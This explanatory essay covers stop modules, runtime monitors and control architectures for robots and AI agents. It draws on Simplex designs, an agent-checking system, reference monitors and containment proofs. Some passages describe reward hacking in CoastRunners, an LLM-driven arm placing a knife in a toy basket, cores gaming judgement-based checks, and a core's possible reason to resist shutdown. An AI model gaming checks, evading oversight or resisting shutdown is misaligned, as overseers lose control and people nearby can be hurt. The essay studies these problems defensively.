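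Prather and Keller found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright by itself. The main attempt to fill this gap is ISO 25785-1, a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to ISO, it covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft stage. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the project started in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. The draft excludes homes and places open to the public, where an untrained person is most likely to be near the robot.

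ISO has already finished a different standard for legged robots, ISO 18646-5, which specifies how to test their walking. But this standard is not intended for verifying safety requirements (ISO, 2026), so a robot could do very well on its tests and still have no safe way to stop.

China is moving faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports. Many of their other figures concern performance, such as a success rate of at least 90% when picking up rigid objects. Mandatory safety rules are at an earlier stage. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for nine compulsory standards, including one on humanoids' mechanical safety.

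Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes a Chinese framework that requires a robot to go to a safe state if it loses contact with its control system, for example by freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing is fine for a robot standing on both feet but would probably make one in mid-stride fall, so a usable rule would have to depend on what the robot was doing when the link failed.

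### Stopping in steps

In a chemical plant, there may be no single action that is safe. Perez explains that the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and that stopping it abruptly can release them.

Suppose a reaction in a tank of ten tonnes of liquid gives off 500 kilowatts of heat, which pumped cooling water carries away. If someone cuts all power, the pump stops but the reaction continues. With a typical heat capacity for such a liquid, the tank warms by about 1.5 degrees a minute. As a rule of thumb, reaction rates double with every 10-degree rise, so in less than seven minutes the tank is producing heat at about twice the original rate.

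The operators should instead close the valve that feeds in fresh chemicals, keep the pump and stirrer running until the temperature falls, release the pressure, and only then switch off the pump. For a plant like this, the module's table would hold a programme of steps for each code instead of a single action. Each step needs an action, a sensor reading to wait for, and a time limit. Because the sensor may be broken, the module does something else if the time limit passes without the expected reading.

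Perez describes safety systems in industrial plants, made of sensors, logic and shutdown valves, that bring the process to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common arrangement, losing power or signal also drives the process towards that state. Relief valves and physical containment protect against failures that the automatic shutdown misses.

A shutdown programme makes the module more complicated. If it has ten steps and a sensor could be broken at any of them, it is hard to test exhaustively. It also gives attackers more to target. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant built to reprogram the safety controllers. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. This is a good reason to keep the shutdown programme in read-only memory, even though the plant's owner will have to replace a chip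 whenever the process changes.

Halting a software agent can also leave things in a dangerous condition, even though the agent has no heat or momentum. Suppose an agent is moving two million customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each batch from the old one as it goes. If somebody halts it after 1.2 million, neither database is complete, and the batch in progress may be in both. Perez adds that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

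*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends using transactions, which are groups of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. If the agent stops between debiting one account and crediting another, the database undoes the debit. A transaction can't recall an email or a payment that has already left the company, so those need compensating actions, such as a refund. The paper also recommends idempotency keys, which are unique numbers attached to requests. If a restarted agent doesn't know whether a payment went through, it can send the request again with the same number, and the bank will pay only once.

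But a refund needs access to the payment account, and the bluntest way to stop a software agent is to revoke that access. There is a case for two stop codes. The first lets the agent finish the current batch but start nothing new, like a category 1 stop, and the second revokes all access at once, like a category 0 stop. If the agent may be doing harm on purpose, the operator should use the second code rather than wait for the batch to finish, and leave the cleanup to a small conventional program with its own credentials.

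### Starting again

A machine shouldn't start merely because someone has cancelled the stop. On the MiR robot, a person has to release every emergency stop button and then press a separate Restart button on the robot itself. They have to walk over to the robot to do this, so they can see if someone is lying under the arm. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* notes that the American standard NFPA 79 also requires a reset after a category 0 stop.

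Restarting can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong, because switching off the core's computer erases its working memory, which holds the plan it was following. "Halt the core" should therefore block the movement commands at once, freeze the processor, copy the memory to storage that the core can't write to, and only then switch the computer off. Freezing the processor first prevents the core from sending messages during the copy.

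When the robot restarts, the module must discard every command the core sent during the stop, or the wheels may carry out an instruction from an hour ago. The core should then scan the surroundings again before the robot moves, since people may have shifted the crates.

Someone also has to decide whether the robot is fit to run. This requires someone who can inspect the robot and its load, and someone who can read the log and judge what caused the trouble. In a small warehouse one person may do both, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the day's deliveries. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of what people must preserve after a stop or when operation may resume.

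Perez gives one example of a careful restart. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two AI models from all users after a US government order, which the government justified by citing a way around the models' safeguards. The company trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method, then restored access in stages. It based the restart on evidence about that particular fault rather than on how much time had passed.

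Suppose a false stop costs $50 in delay and an injury costs $1 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an injury exceeds 1 in 20,000, so one person's bad feeling about a robot near a ladder is enough to justify a stop. To restart the robot, somebody has to be confident that the chance is now below about 1 in 20,000, shortly after seeing it do something alarming, and that requires an inspection and an explanation.

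The figures change when the stop itself is dangerous. If cutting the power makes a humanoid robot fall on a bystander once in 1,000 times, the supervisor should use the code that cuts the power only when the chance of an injury without it exceeds about 1 in 1,000. Below that, a code that makes the robot kneel would be better.

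## Can the fixed module do more than answer codes?

Stopping a robot by code takes time. Suppose the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice that the warehouse robot is heading for a ladder and press the right button. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 2.25 metres in that time and another 0.75 metres while braking. It will therefore hit anything in its path within three metres, even if the supervisor is watching.

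The module could instead step in without a code when it detects danger. It would then need a definition of danger and would have to check the core's commands against it before relaying them. Existing checks range from a short formula to a second language model.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, worked out the best-understood version. His paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. An engineer has a slow program that is proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The engineer runs the fast one under a time limit and lets it reorder the list, but not add, change or delete anything. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is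 correct whatever the fast program does.

This works because checking a list is much easier than sorting one. Motor commands are harder to check, since nobody can tell whether "left wheel forward" is correct just by looking at it. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to.

The Simplex architecture has three parts. The advanced controller is capable but unverified, like the learning core. The baseline controller is simple and verified, and it only has to keep the machine safe. The decision module chooses between them many times a second. It passes the advanced controller's action only if the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe after that action, and otherwise it uses the baseline controller's action. In the two-part design, the baseline controller and the decision module would both belong to the fixed module.

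Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its sophisticated normal flight controller was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle. Crenshaw (2008) describes this approach as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

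The scheme's safety follows by induction. Let *R* be the set of states from which the baseline can keep the machine safe indefinitely. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) call this the recoverable region. They specify that no state in *R* is unsafe, and that if the baseline acts from a state in *R*, the next state is also in *R*.

Suppose the machine starts in *R* and is still in *R* at some later check. If the decision module passes the core's action, it has confirmed that the next state is in *R*. If it rejects the action, the baseline acts, and the next state is in *R* by the second property. So the machine is in *R* at the following check too, and at every check after that. Since *R* contains no unsafe states, the machine never reaches one.

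The proof holds for any core, even one that is badly trained, broken or hostile, as long as the engineers have described the machine accurately and listed the unsafe states correctly.

### A cart and a wall

A cart is rolling towards a wall at 2 m/s. It can brake or accelerate at 4 m/s², and the decision module checks it every 50 milliseconds. The baseline controller brakes as hard as it can, as in Phan and colleagues' ground rover example. The braking distance from speed *v* at deceleration *b* is *v*²/(2*b*), which is 0.5 metres for the cart.

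Handing over at 0.5 metres would be too late, because the core can do something unhelpful between two checks. The worst it can do is accelerate for the whole 50 milliseconds:

- The cart covers 2 × 0.05 + ½ × 4 × 0.05² = 0.105 metres.
- Its speed rises to 2.2 metres per second.
- From that speed it needs 2.2² / (2 × 4) = 0.605 metres to stop.

The sum is 0.71 metres, so the baseline must take over by the time the cart is 0.71 metres from the wall. If the module waited until 0.55 metres, the cart could speed up for one more interval and hit the wall at about 1.1 metres per second. If the module checked only whether the next position touches the wall, it would not intervene at 0.2 metres, where the next position is still clear, and the cart would then hit the wall at about 2 metres per second.

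A module that reads the proposed command doesn't have to assume the worst-case command. If the core proposes to coast, the cart will cover 0.1 metres and then need 0.5 metres to stop, so the module can allow coasting until 0.6 metres remain.

Slower checks need much more room:

| Time between checks | Distance at which the baseline must take over |
|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.54 metres |
| 50 milliseconds | 0.71 metres |
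| 200 milliseconds | 1.46 metres |
| 500 milliseconds | 3.5 metres |

The figures depend on an accurate description of the cart. If worn brakes slow it at 3 m/s² instead of 4, a cart that has just sped up to 2.2 m/s needs 0.81 metres to stop but has only about 0.61. The manufacturer should base the calculation on the worst brakes it expects, which moves the handover to 0.91 metres and leaves the core with slightly less freedom.

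The module also needs the distance to the wall. If it takes this from the core's camera system, an error there defeats the check, so it should have its own distance sensor. This is easy to provide for a wall but much harder for a hazard that only a trained vision system can recognise.

### Handing control back

Phan and colleagues explain that in the traditional Simplex architecture, the baseline stays in control permanently once it takes over. They add rules for handing control back. One is to wait until the machine is well inside the boundary. Another is to simulate the core for a while and hand back control only if the core would not trigger another takeover. Without such a rule, the cart might switch between braking and accelerating every 50 milliseconds.

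The module can release the cart by itself after a routine takeover near a wall. It goes on applying the same check to every command, so the core gets no extra power when it regains control. After a stop code, the warehouse robot's "resume" command comes from a person, because the supervisor who sent the code may have seen something that the module cannot detect, and only a person can tell whether it has gone away.

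Phan and colleagues also found that how the core trains alongside the module matters a great deal. They trained controllers to balance an inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms and two ways of handling bad actions. Some controllers learned from the baseline's action, which replaced the bad one. Others learned from their own bad action, with a large penalty attached. Every controller was tested from the same 1,000 random starting positions. Those trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did.

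A core that trains behind a silent safety net may therefore come to depend on it. That is tolerable while the net works perfectly, but the manufacturer will want to know how often the baseline takes over. A rising number of takeovers is a good reason to inspect the robot, even if it hasn't hit anything.

### Checking a plan instead of making one

A baseline that only brakes is easy to verify, but a car on a motorway needs one that can reach the hard shoulder. A program that steers through traffic is large, and verifying it may be nearly as hard as verifying the core.

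*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which an unverified program, the baseline, makes emergency plans and a verified one, the decision module, checks them. At each step the core proposes a command. The baseline, which may itself be a neural network, extends the command into a complete plan that ends somewhere safe. The decision module then simulates the plan. If the system stays safe throughout the plan and indefinitely afterwards, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If not, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

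Suppose the cart is 0.75 metres from the wall and the core proposes to accelerate. The baseline extends this to "accelerate for one interval, brake for eleven, then keep the brakes on". In simulation the cart stops 4 centimetres from the wall, so the module accepts the plan. At the next check the core proposes to accelerate again, but every plan that begins this way hits the wall. The module rejects the proposal and uses the stored plan, whose next command is to brake.

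The proof is again by induction. The system must start with a safe plan, and the module replaces its stored plan only with one that has passed the check, so it always holds a plan that is safe from the current state. If the core crashes, the baseline produces nonsense, or the simulation runs out of time, the stored plan still works.

This proof would also hold for a module that rejected everything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. If the core only ever proposes commands that leave a way out, the baseline always finds that way out, and the module accepts every safe plan, then the core's own commands control the machine at every step. Real components will not fully meet these conditions, so the module will sometimes take over unnecessarily.

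In one case study, neural networks steered a group of F-16 fighters, which cannot stop in mid-air. Two of the aircraft collided when the networks flew them alone. With the check in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, and they fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

In the car example, the module now only has to confirm that a proposed route reaches the hard shoulder, rather than find one itself. It still needs a model of the car and of how the surrounding traffic might move, and it has to run the check several times a second. The verified part therefore now contains a simulator, which is much more complex than a table of four codes.

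*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) keeps a verified baseline and addresses a different weakness. Proofs about moving machines rely on cautious approximations, so the region they certify is usually smaller than the region that is actually safe, and the baseline interrupts the core unnecessarily.

Their system learns from these interruptions. When the core proposes a command that would leave the certified region, the baseline takes over, and the system analyses the state the core was heading for. If it can prove that the baseline would have handled that state safely, it adds the state and those that follow from it to the region, and the core may go there next time. If it can't, it looks for a patch, a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the region. They applied the method to a simulated car on a race track.

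They also go beyond the rule "never enter an unsafe state" to rules with deadlines. A warehouse could require, for instance, that the robot slow to walking pace within one second of a person entering an aisle.

The drawback is that the module is no longer entirely fixed, because the enlarged region has to be in writable memory. A corrupted entry there could let the cart hit the wall, just as a corrupted program could. It would probably be better to collect the blocked commands, run the proofs at the manufacturer and load the larger region as a signed update. The robot would keep blocking some safe commands for a few weeks longer, but nothing in the warehouse could then alter its limits.

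### A controller above replaceable solvers

All these designs need someone to specify in advance which states are unsafe. Sometimes the machine avoids those states but still does the wrong job.

*Addressing corrigibility in near-future AI systems* (Erez Firt, *AI and Ethics*, 2024) proposes a controller that can replace the learning program if it pursues the wrong thing, without giving that program any part in the decision. Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward for what it does, and researchers usually treat the trained program as the agent. Firt treats it as a replaceable "solver" under the controller, and the whole system as the agent.

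Firt's example is a failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, reported in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players are meant to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

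Under Firt's architecture, the controller can replace the boat's program with another solver without first correcting it, but it has to detect the problem. If it judges solvers by score, it will rate this one above a human. It needs a different measure, such as the number of checkpoints passed. The separation provides a secure place to keep that measure, but someone still has to think of it, and most jobs outside a racing game have no equally simple equivalent of "finish the course."

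### Checks on a software agent

*Parallax* applies the split to agents that work with files, email and databases. The language model runs in a process that has no access to files, the network or the command line. All it can do is send proposals to another process, the engine, which holds the tools. The engine passes each proposal through up to four layers of checks:

1. Written rules allow or forbid an action according to its type and target.
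2. A list of known danger patterns and a small trained classifier, both set at installation, look at the content.
3. A separate language model evaluates doubtful cases.
4. A person decides what is left, and the engine blocks the action if nobody replies within five minutes.

An error in any layer also blocks the action. The engine saves a copy of anything it is about to delete or overwrite, so the owner can undo local mistakes.

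In early runs, three current models refused every harmful request on their own, so the engine's checks went untested. *Parallax* therefore replaces the model with a test program that sends harmful actions straight to the engine, as a completely compromised core might. In the default configuration, the engine blocked 277 of 280 harmful actions (98.9%) and allowed all 50 legitimate ones. The strictest configuration blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones.

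The same person designed the checks, wrote the test cases and revised the rules when early runs exposed gaps. So the 98.9% score partly reflects cases the designer had already seen when revising the rules. The test is good evidence that the engine doesn't carry out what the checks reject. It also shows that the rules cover the kinds of harm their designer had in mind. It cannot show how often the checks would stop attacks that other people invent. To measure that, outsiders would have to write new cases after the rules were final.

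The false-alarm figure is also weak, because it comes from only 50 legitimate actions. Even with no errors in that sample, the true rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 legitimate actions a day could have about 58 of them wrongly blocked.

The written rules settled 43 of the 280 cases, the patterns and the classifier 163, the second language model 73, and a person one. The three actions that got through were all ambiguous, and the second language model had approved them. This model is deliberately given none of the conversation, so that the core can't manipulate it. But it also isn't given the reason for the action, which sometimes determines whether the action is harmful. More context would probably improve its decisions but also make it easier to manipulate.

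The layers also differ greatly in speed. The written rules take less than a millisecond, while the classifier and the second language model each take about two seconds. According to *Parallax*, the classifier should become much faster. Someone sending an email won't notice a two-second delay, but if the cart's module took two seconds between checks, the baseline would have to take control 24.5 metres from the wall.

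The third layer is not really fixed, either. In the test, it was a model that an outside company ran on its own computers. The company can update or withdraw such a model at any time, and a fixed module is supposed to prevent that kind of drift.

### Robots that run on language models

A robot can obey every limit on its motion and still do something dangerous. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm in three household tasks. The instructions included putting a knife in a toy basket and vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl. The surrounding software limited movements that were too fast or out of bounds, much as the cart's module would, but an arm can put a knife in a toy basket without breaking either limit.

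The model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other attempts failed because the arm was clumsy. Grover also cites an earlier test, RoboHarm, in which the same model refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions.

Grover then gave the model the instruction and the camera images from the start of each trial, and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 and explained the danger each time, and it agreed to all 15 harmless comparison instructions. The model could recognise the hazard but hardly considered it while acting. In 464 calls during the robot trials, the available reasoning and notes mentioned the harm only three times. The software let the model give up, but described that option as being for impossible goals.

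Grover's remedy is to have the software always put this fixed question to the model before the first movement, and stop if the answer is no. The answer still comes from the core, so the check is useful when the core would otherwise act without considering the question, but a core with harmful goals could just answer yes. Grover also ran the check on recorded images, not on a moving robot, and with 15 trials, the true rate of refusal could be as low as 80%. A question asked before the first movement also can't catch a hazard that arises later.

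*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system called Thea, whose fixed checks don't depend on the model's answer. A language model chooses the robot's next action, but its request goes through conventional code that the model "can neither skip nor persuade". Before the base moves, this code measures the free space in four directions. It shortens a movement that is too long and blocks navigation if there is no room in any direction. It also halts the robot after a set number of failures. Wang and colleagues call this an initial attempt and leave force limits and safety around people for later work.

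Thea's check would keep the robot off the furniture but would let it put the knife in the toy basket. Grover's question would probably catch that mistake, but it doesn't check distances. A household robot needs both kinds of check, and only the distance check is simple enough to belong in a small fixed module.

### Fixing what the core wants

A manufacturer could fix the core's goals instead of checking its actions. In theory, the core would then have no harmful plans for a module to block.

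Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines such a design by LeCun, who was then the company's chief AI scientist. One of its six modules calculates a single number, the cost, which represents the agent's discomfort. Training cannot change the hard-wired part of the cost, which covers immediate matters such as damage to the machine or the violation of built-in constraints. Beside it, a trainable "critic" predicts how large the hard-wired cost will be later. The agent plans by searching for the actions with the lowest expected cost.

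A hard-wired cost affects behaviour only through the core's predictions, whereas a relay cuts the power whatever the core has learned. If the critic wrongly predicts zero cost for a shortcut past the ladder, the robot takes it, and the hard-wired part registers the damage afterwards.

The cost function also needs inputs. Sensors can easily measure battery charge and the force on a bumper, but not whether a person is in pain, so the hard-wired part would have to rely on the core's perception for that. As the core learns, its perception changes, so the meaning of the inputs drifts even though the formula stays the same. The manufacturer could freeze a trained classifier along with the formula, but the robot would then keep whatever mistakes the classifier had when it was frozen.

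Even when a cost is measured well, the agent can reduce it in unwanted ways. A robot with a cost for every impact its bumper registers can drive carefully, but it can also stand still all day or press the bumper against something soft. The agent is designed to look for low-cost plans, and LeCun's cost module also passes back information on which changes to a plan would lower the cost. This helps the agent plan efficiently, but it also helps it find flaws in the cost formula just as efficiently. If damage to the machine counts as a cost, the core may also have a reason to avoid being switched off in a way that damages it.

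Ben Goertzel's GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture) is a design for an AI that rewrites itself without losing its original goal. One component searches for better versions of the program that runs the system. A goal evaluator, which the search may not change, estimates how well each version would achieve the goal, and the system adopts a version only if it scores higher than the current one. Goertzel supports the design with an informal argument, not a proof.

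GOLEM depends heavily on the evaluator's accuracy, because searching through many candidates tends to select programs the evaluator overrates. Suppose 1,000 candidate programs are equally good, and the evaluator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The program with the highest score will then look about 32 points better than it is. The system adopts that program, lets it search for its own replacement, and repeats the process. More accurate estimates would help, but the evaluator has to assess programs that may be far more capable than any its designers tested.

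### What the module loses by judging more

The four-code module is easy to verify because a test team can try everything it does. The cart's module has two measured inputs and one formula, so an engineer can prove that it works over the whole range of speeds and distances. Checking a plan for the car takes a simulator and assumptions about other drivers. To recognise the knife and the toy basket, a module would have to process two camera images of 307,200 pixels each, and nobody can define a toy basket in pixels. Without that definition, an engineer can't prove the program correct, so the manufacturer has to rely on testing, as it does for the core.

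Sha requires three things of the simple part: faults in the complex part must not corrupt it, it must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the designers have allowed for. A trained classifier in a sealed box can meet the first requirement and, on fast enough hardware, the second, but nobody knows how to verify that it meets the third.

A more ambitious check is also easier to game. For the cart, passing the check is the same as being safe, provided the brakes perform as described. Phan and colleagues could train a controller against their check without harm because the only way to stop triggering it was to stay recoverable. But a second language model's approval is only correlated with harmlessness. A core trained against this check learns to win approval, either by behaving well or by making proposals that the model wrongly judges harmless. The points in CoastRunners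 failed as a training signal in the same way.

The manufacturer can reduce the problem by keeping the check out of the core's training and, where possible, hiding it from the core. In Thea, a separate evaluator judges whether each manipulation succeeded, and the model that plans the robot's actions has no access to the criterion. This precaution is sensible for a check based on judgement but unnecessary for the cart's formula. A capable core may still infer a hidden criterion from enough verdicts.

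A core that keeps trying is more likely to get a harmful action past a judgement-based check, even without training. Suppose a check passes 3 harmful actions in 280, as in the *Parallax* test, and its errors are independent. A core that proposes 100 harmful actions has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one through. If the module halts the core after three rejections, the chance falls to about 3%. A counter that does this is small enough to verify, and it probably adds more safety than a modest improvement in the check itself.

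False alarms limit how strict the check can be. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the check wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 20 false alarms a day and catches one harmful action every five days. After a month, few operators would still read the alarms carefully. *Parallax* makes the same point about its strictest setting and warns that users who see too many harmless actions blocked will turn the protection off.

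It seems best to keep judgement in separate layers above the module. Conventional code or another language model can examine the core's proposals and request one of the module's existing stop actions when something looks wrong. These layers should not be able to send "resume" or cancel a supervisor's code. The formula for braking distance is simple enough to go inside the module, on the same circuit as "hold position". "Cut motor power" should stay on its own circuit, with no input from the other circuit or the higher layers. A mistake in a higher layer could then cause a needless stop or miss a danger, but it couldn't hold the relay closed when the supervisor presses the button.

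## What can be proved about such a system?

If "cut motor power" has its own small circuit, the manufacturer can promise that when a valid code reaches the module, every actuator behind the module will reach its stop state within a set time *T*, whatever the core computes. For the warehouse robot, the stop state is wheels and arm at rest with the motors off, and *T* is a little over a second.

This guarantee is conditional. It doesn't ensure that anyone will send the code, that the radio will transmit it, or that the robot will have done no harm before the code arrives. It also doesn't cover actuators that bypass the module, such as a loudspeaker wired directly to the core's computer. But it requires no assumptions about how the core reasons or what goals it has.

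### The proof and its five premises

The proof's premises are complete mediation, tamper resistance, a correct module, secret keys and a reachable safe state. Suppose a valid "cut motor power" command arrives while the robot is rolling at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second.

1. The module's program, keys and wiring are as the manufacturer left them, because the core can't alter them (tamper resistance).
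2. A module in that condition accepts every valid code and opens the relay within, say, 25 milliseconds (correct module).
3. From then on the motors have no power, because the only path from the battery runs through the relay (complete mediation). The core can go on sending commands, but they have no effect.
4. Springs apply the brakes, which bring the robot to rest within one second from any speed it can reach (reachable safe state). *T* is therefore 1.025 seconds.
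5. The robot stays at rest until the module accepts a "resume" code, which the core can't produce without the key (secret keys).

The keys matter only in the last step. A thief who has them can't prevent the relay from opening, but can close it again a moment later. The thief could also disrupt the module's counter so that the supervisor's next code was no longer valid, which would make the guarantee useless even though it still held.

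The core determines what the robot is doing when the code arrives, so *T* in step 4 has to be the longest stopping time from any state the core could have brought about. If the core could drive the wheels at 3 metres per second, braking would take two seconds, and longer on a downhill ramp. Something outside the core's control, such as the gearing of the motors, therefore has to limit the speed.

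The manufacturer also has to show that the stop state is safe, since a suction gripper will drop its crate even if all five steps go as planned.

### The reference monitor

The first three premises date from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) was mainly worried about a user with legitimate access who writes a program to take control of the machine. The study proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, invoked on every attempt, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

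Anderson showed how a Honeywell operating system of the time failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

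The same reasoning applies to exceptions in a robot. If a maintenance port leads to the motors without passing through the module, any laptop a technician plugs into that port becomes part of the module. The manufacturer would then have to show that the laptop is tamper-proof and small enough to analyse, which is hopeless. Routing the port through the module is much easier.

Anderson's reference monitor leaves out user identification, physical security, communications protection and hardware reliability. The robot's designers have to handle all four, with keys, a locked case, a protected radio link and a reliable relay. Anderson's study has no counterpart to the reachable safe state, because a computer that denies access to a file doesn't need to do anything else, while a robot that blocks a wheel command may be halfway down a ramp and still have to reach a safe state.

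### "Never" and "eventually"

A module could also watch the core's commands and halt the robot when the next command would break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce.

Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far and of the step the system is about to take, but no information about the future. It therefore has to reject a run as soon as the run breaks the rule, because the system might stop before later steps put things right. It also has to reach its verdict after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each states that some bad thing never happens. For example, to enforce the rule "Never drive with the arm above 1.5 metres", the module tracks the arm's height and halts the robot before the first command that would break the rule.

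"Every crate eventually reaches the loading bay" is a liveness property, meaning that it requires something good to happen sooner or later. A robot that has carried a crate for six hours could still deliver it in the seventh, so there is no moment at which it has broken the rule, and halting it would only ensure that the crate never arrived. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else, but it can't make the seller provide the service.

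The word "safety" here has little to do with danger. "Never put a blue crate on a red one" is a safety property, while "the robot eventually puts down the crate it is holding over someone's head" is a liveness property. A module that can only halt the robot can't enforce the liveness property, because that requires moving the arm, as a Simplex baseline controller could.

Some rules fit neither category. For example, a customer may want the robot's route to reveal nothing about what is in the crates. Whether a route reveals this depends on the routes the robot would have taken with other contents, but the monitor observes only the actual run. It can still enforce a stricter rule that keeps the contents secret, such as "always take the same route". Stricter rules never break a safety property, but they can make the robot useless, as a rule against all movement would.

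The stop guarantee contains a deadline, and deadlines need special care. "Never let three seconds pass without an answer" is technically a safety property, but Schneider notes that a monitor can't enforce it, because halting a system doesn't stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), make this exact by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by counting the ticks and blocking logins until enough have passed. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because it can't prevent the tick that breaks the deadline.

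In the robot, the module can therefore enforce "no wheel movement for three seconds after the bumper registers a hit", but it can't make the core park within three seconds of receiving a code. A stop code that relied on the core to stop the robot would have no guaranteed *T*. The module can meet its deadline because it opens the relay itself, and the time it needs depends on the relay and the brakes.

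### Does the halting problem rule out control?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue from the halting problem that no such guarantee is possible for a sufficiently intelligent core. The halting problem is to decide, given a program and its input, whether the program will ever finish. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no method gives the right answer for all programs.

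Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They take this to require a procedure, Harm, that examines any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly decides whether running the program would harm people. They then show that no such procedure exists:

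1. Take any program *P* with an input. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *P* in isolation and then does something harmful.
2. HaltHarm harms people if *P* finishes, and otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
3. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that *P* finishes, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every *P*, which is impossible.

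To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine can run any program at all, including HaltHarm.

The proof rules out a module that reads the core's program and always correctly determines in advance whether it will ever do harm. The four-code module checks a tag and opens a relay, without trying to predict harm. This takes the same few steps whatever program the core is running. If the core is running HaltHarm, the supervisor can cut the power while *P* is still running or when the harmful part begins.

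The argument also doesn't apply to the cart's distance check from the Simplex example, because that check examines the next command and the braking distance, not the core's program. It also wouldn't apply to a module that predicted harm but blocked any action it couldn't classify as harmful or harmless. Such a module would raise false alarms, so it wouldn't meet the definition of containment, which requires the strategy to allow every harmless action.

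Alfonseca and colleagues list other questions that no general method can answer. One, the "password checker problem", is whether a given program accepts only a single input. This result rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof that a particular control module does its job of accepting only valid codes. The manufacturer needs a proof for only one program, which it can write with the proof in mind. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but object that a superintelligence can't be restricted in this way and still be useful for the hardest problems. That is a fair objection to verifying the core, but the design only requires the module to be a restricted program.

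Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws a broader conclusion from the same argument and several others. Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI will do and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. Nobody controls the warehouse robot in that sense, because nobody can predict what its core will do. Haider also argues that hard-coded commands run into paradox, since an AI can neither obey nor disobey "Disobey this order" without contradicting itself. This problem affects only machines that interpret orders, which the module doesn't do. Haider recommends putting resources into imperfect ways of reducing risk, and a stop module would be one.

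The halting-problem argument still matters for the supervisor, who has to decide when to send the code. No general procedure can predict without error what an arbitrary core will do, so the supervisor will send some codes too late.

### Can anyone certify the core instead?

An owner who retrains the core every month might hope to prove that each new version will stay corrigible, so that the module is rarely needed. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent that allows such a proof. The agent maximises a weighted total of five separate scores: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on any of the other four. In a mathematical model of a single decision, Nayebi proves that this agent waits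 for approval and leaves the switch working. In a version with many decisions, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on how accurately the agent has learned the scores.

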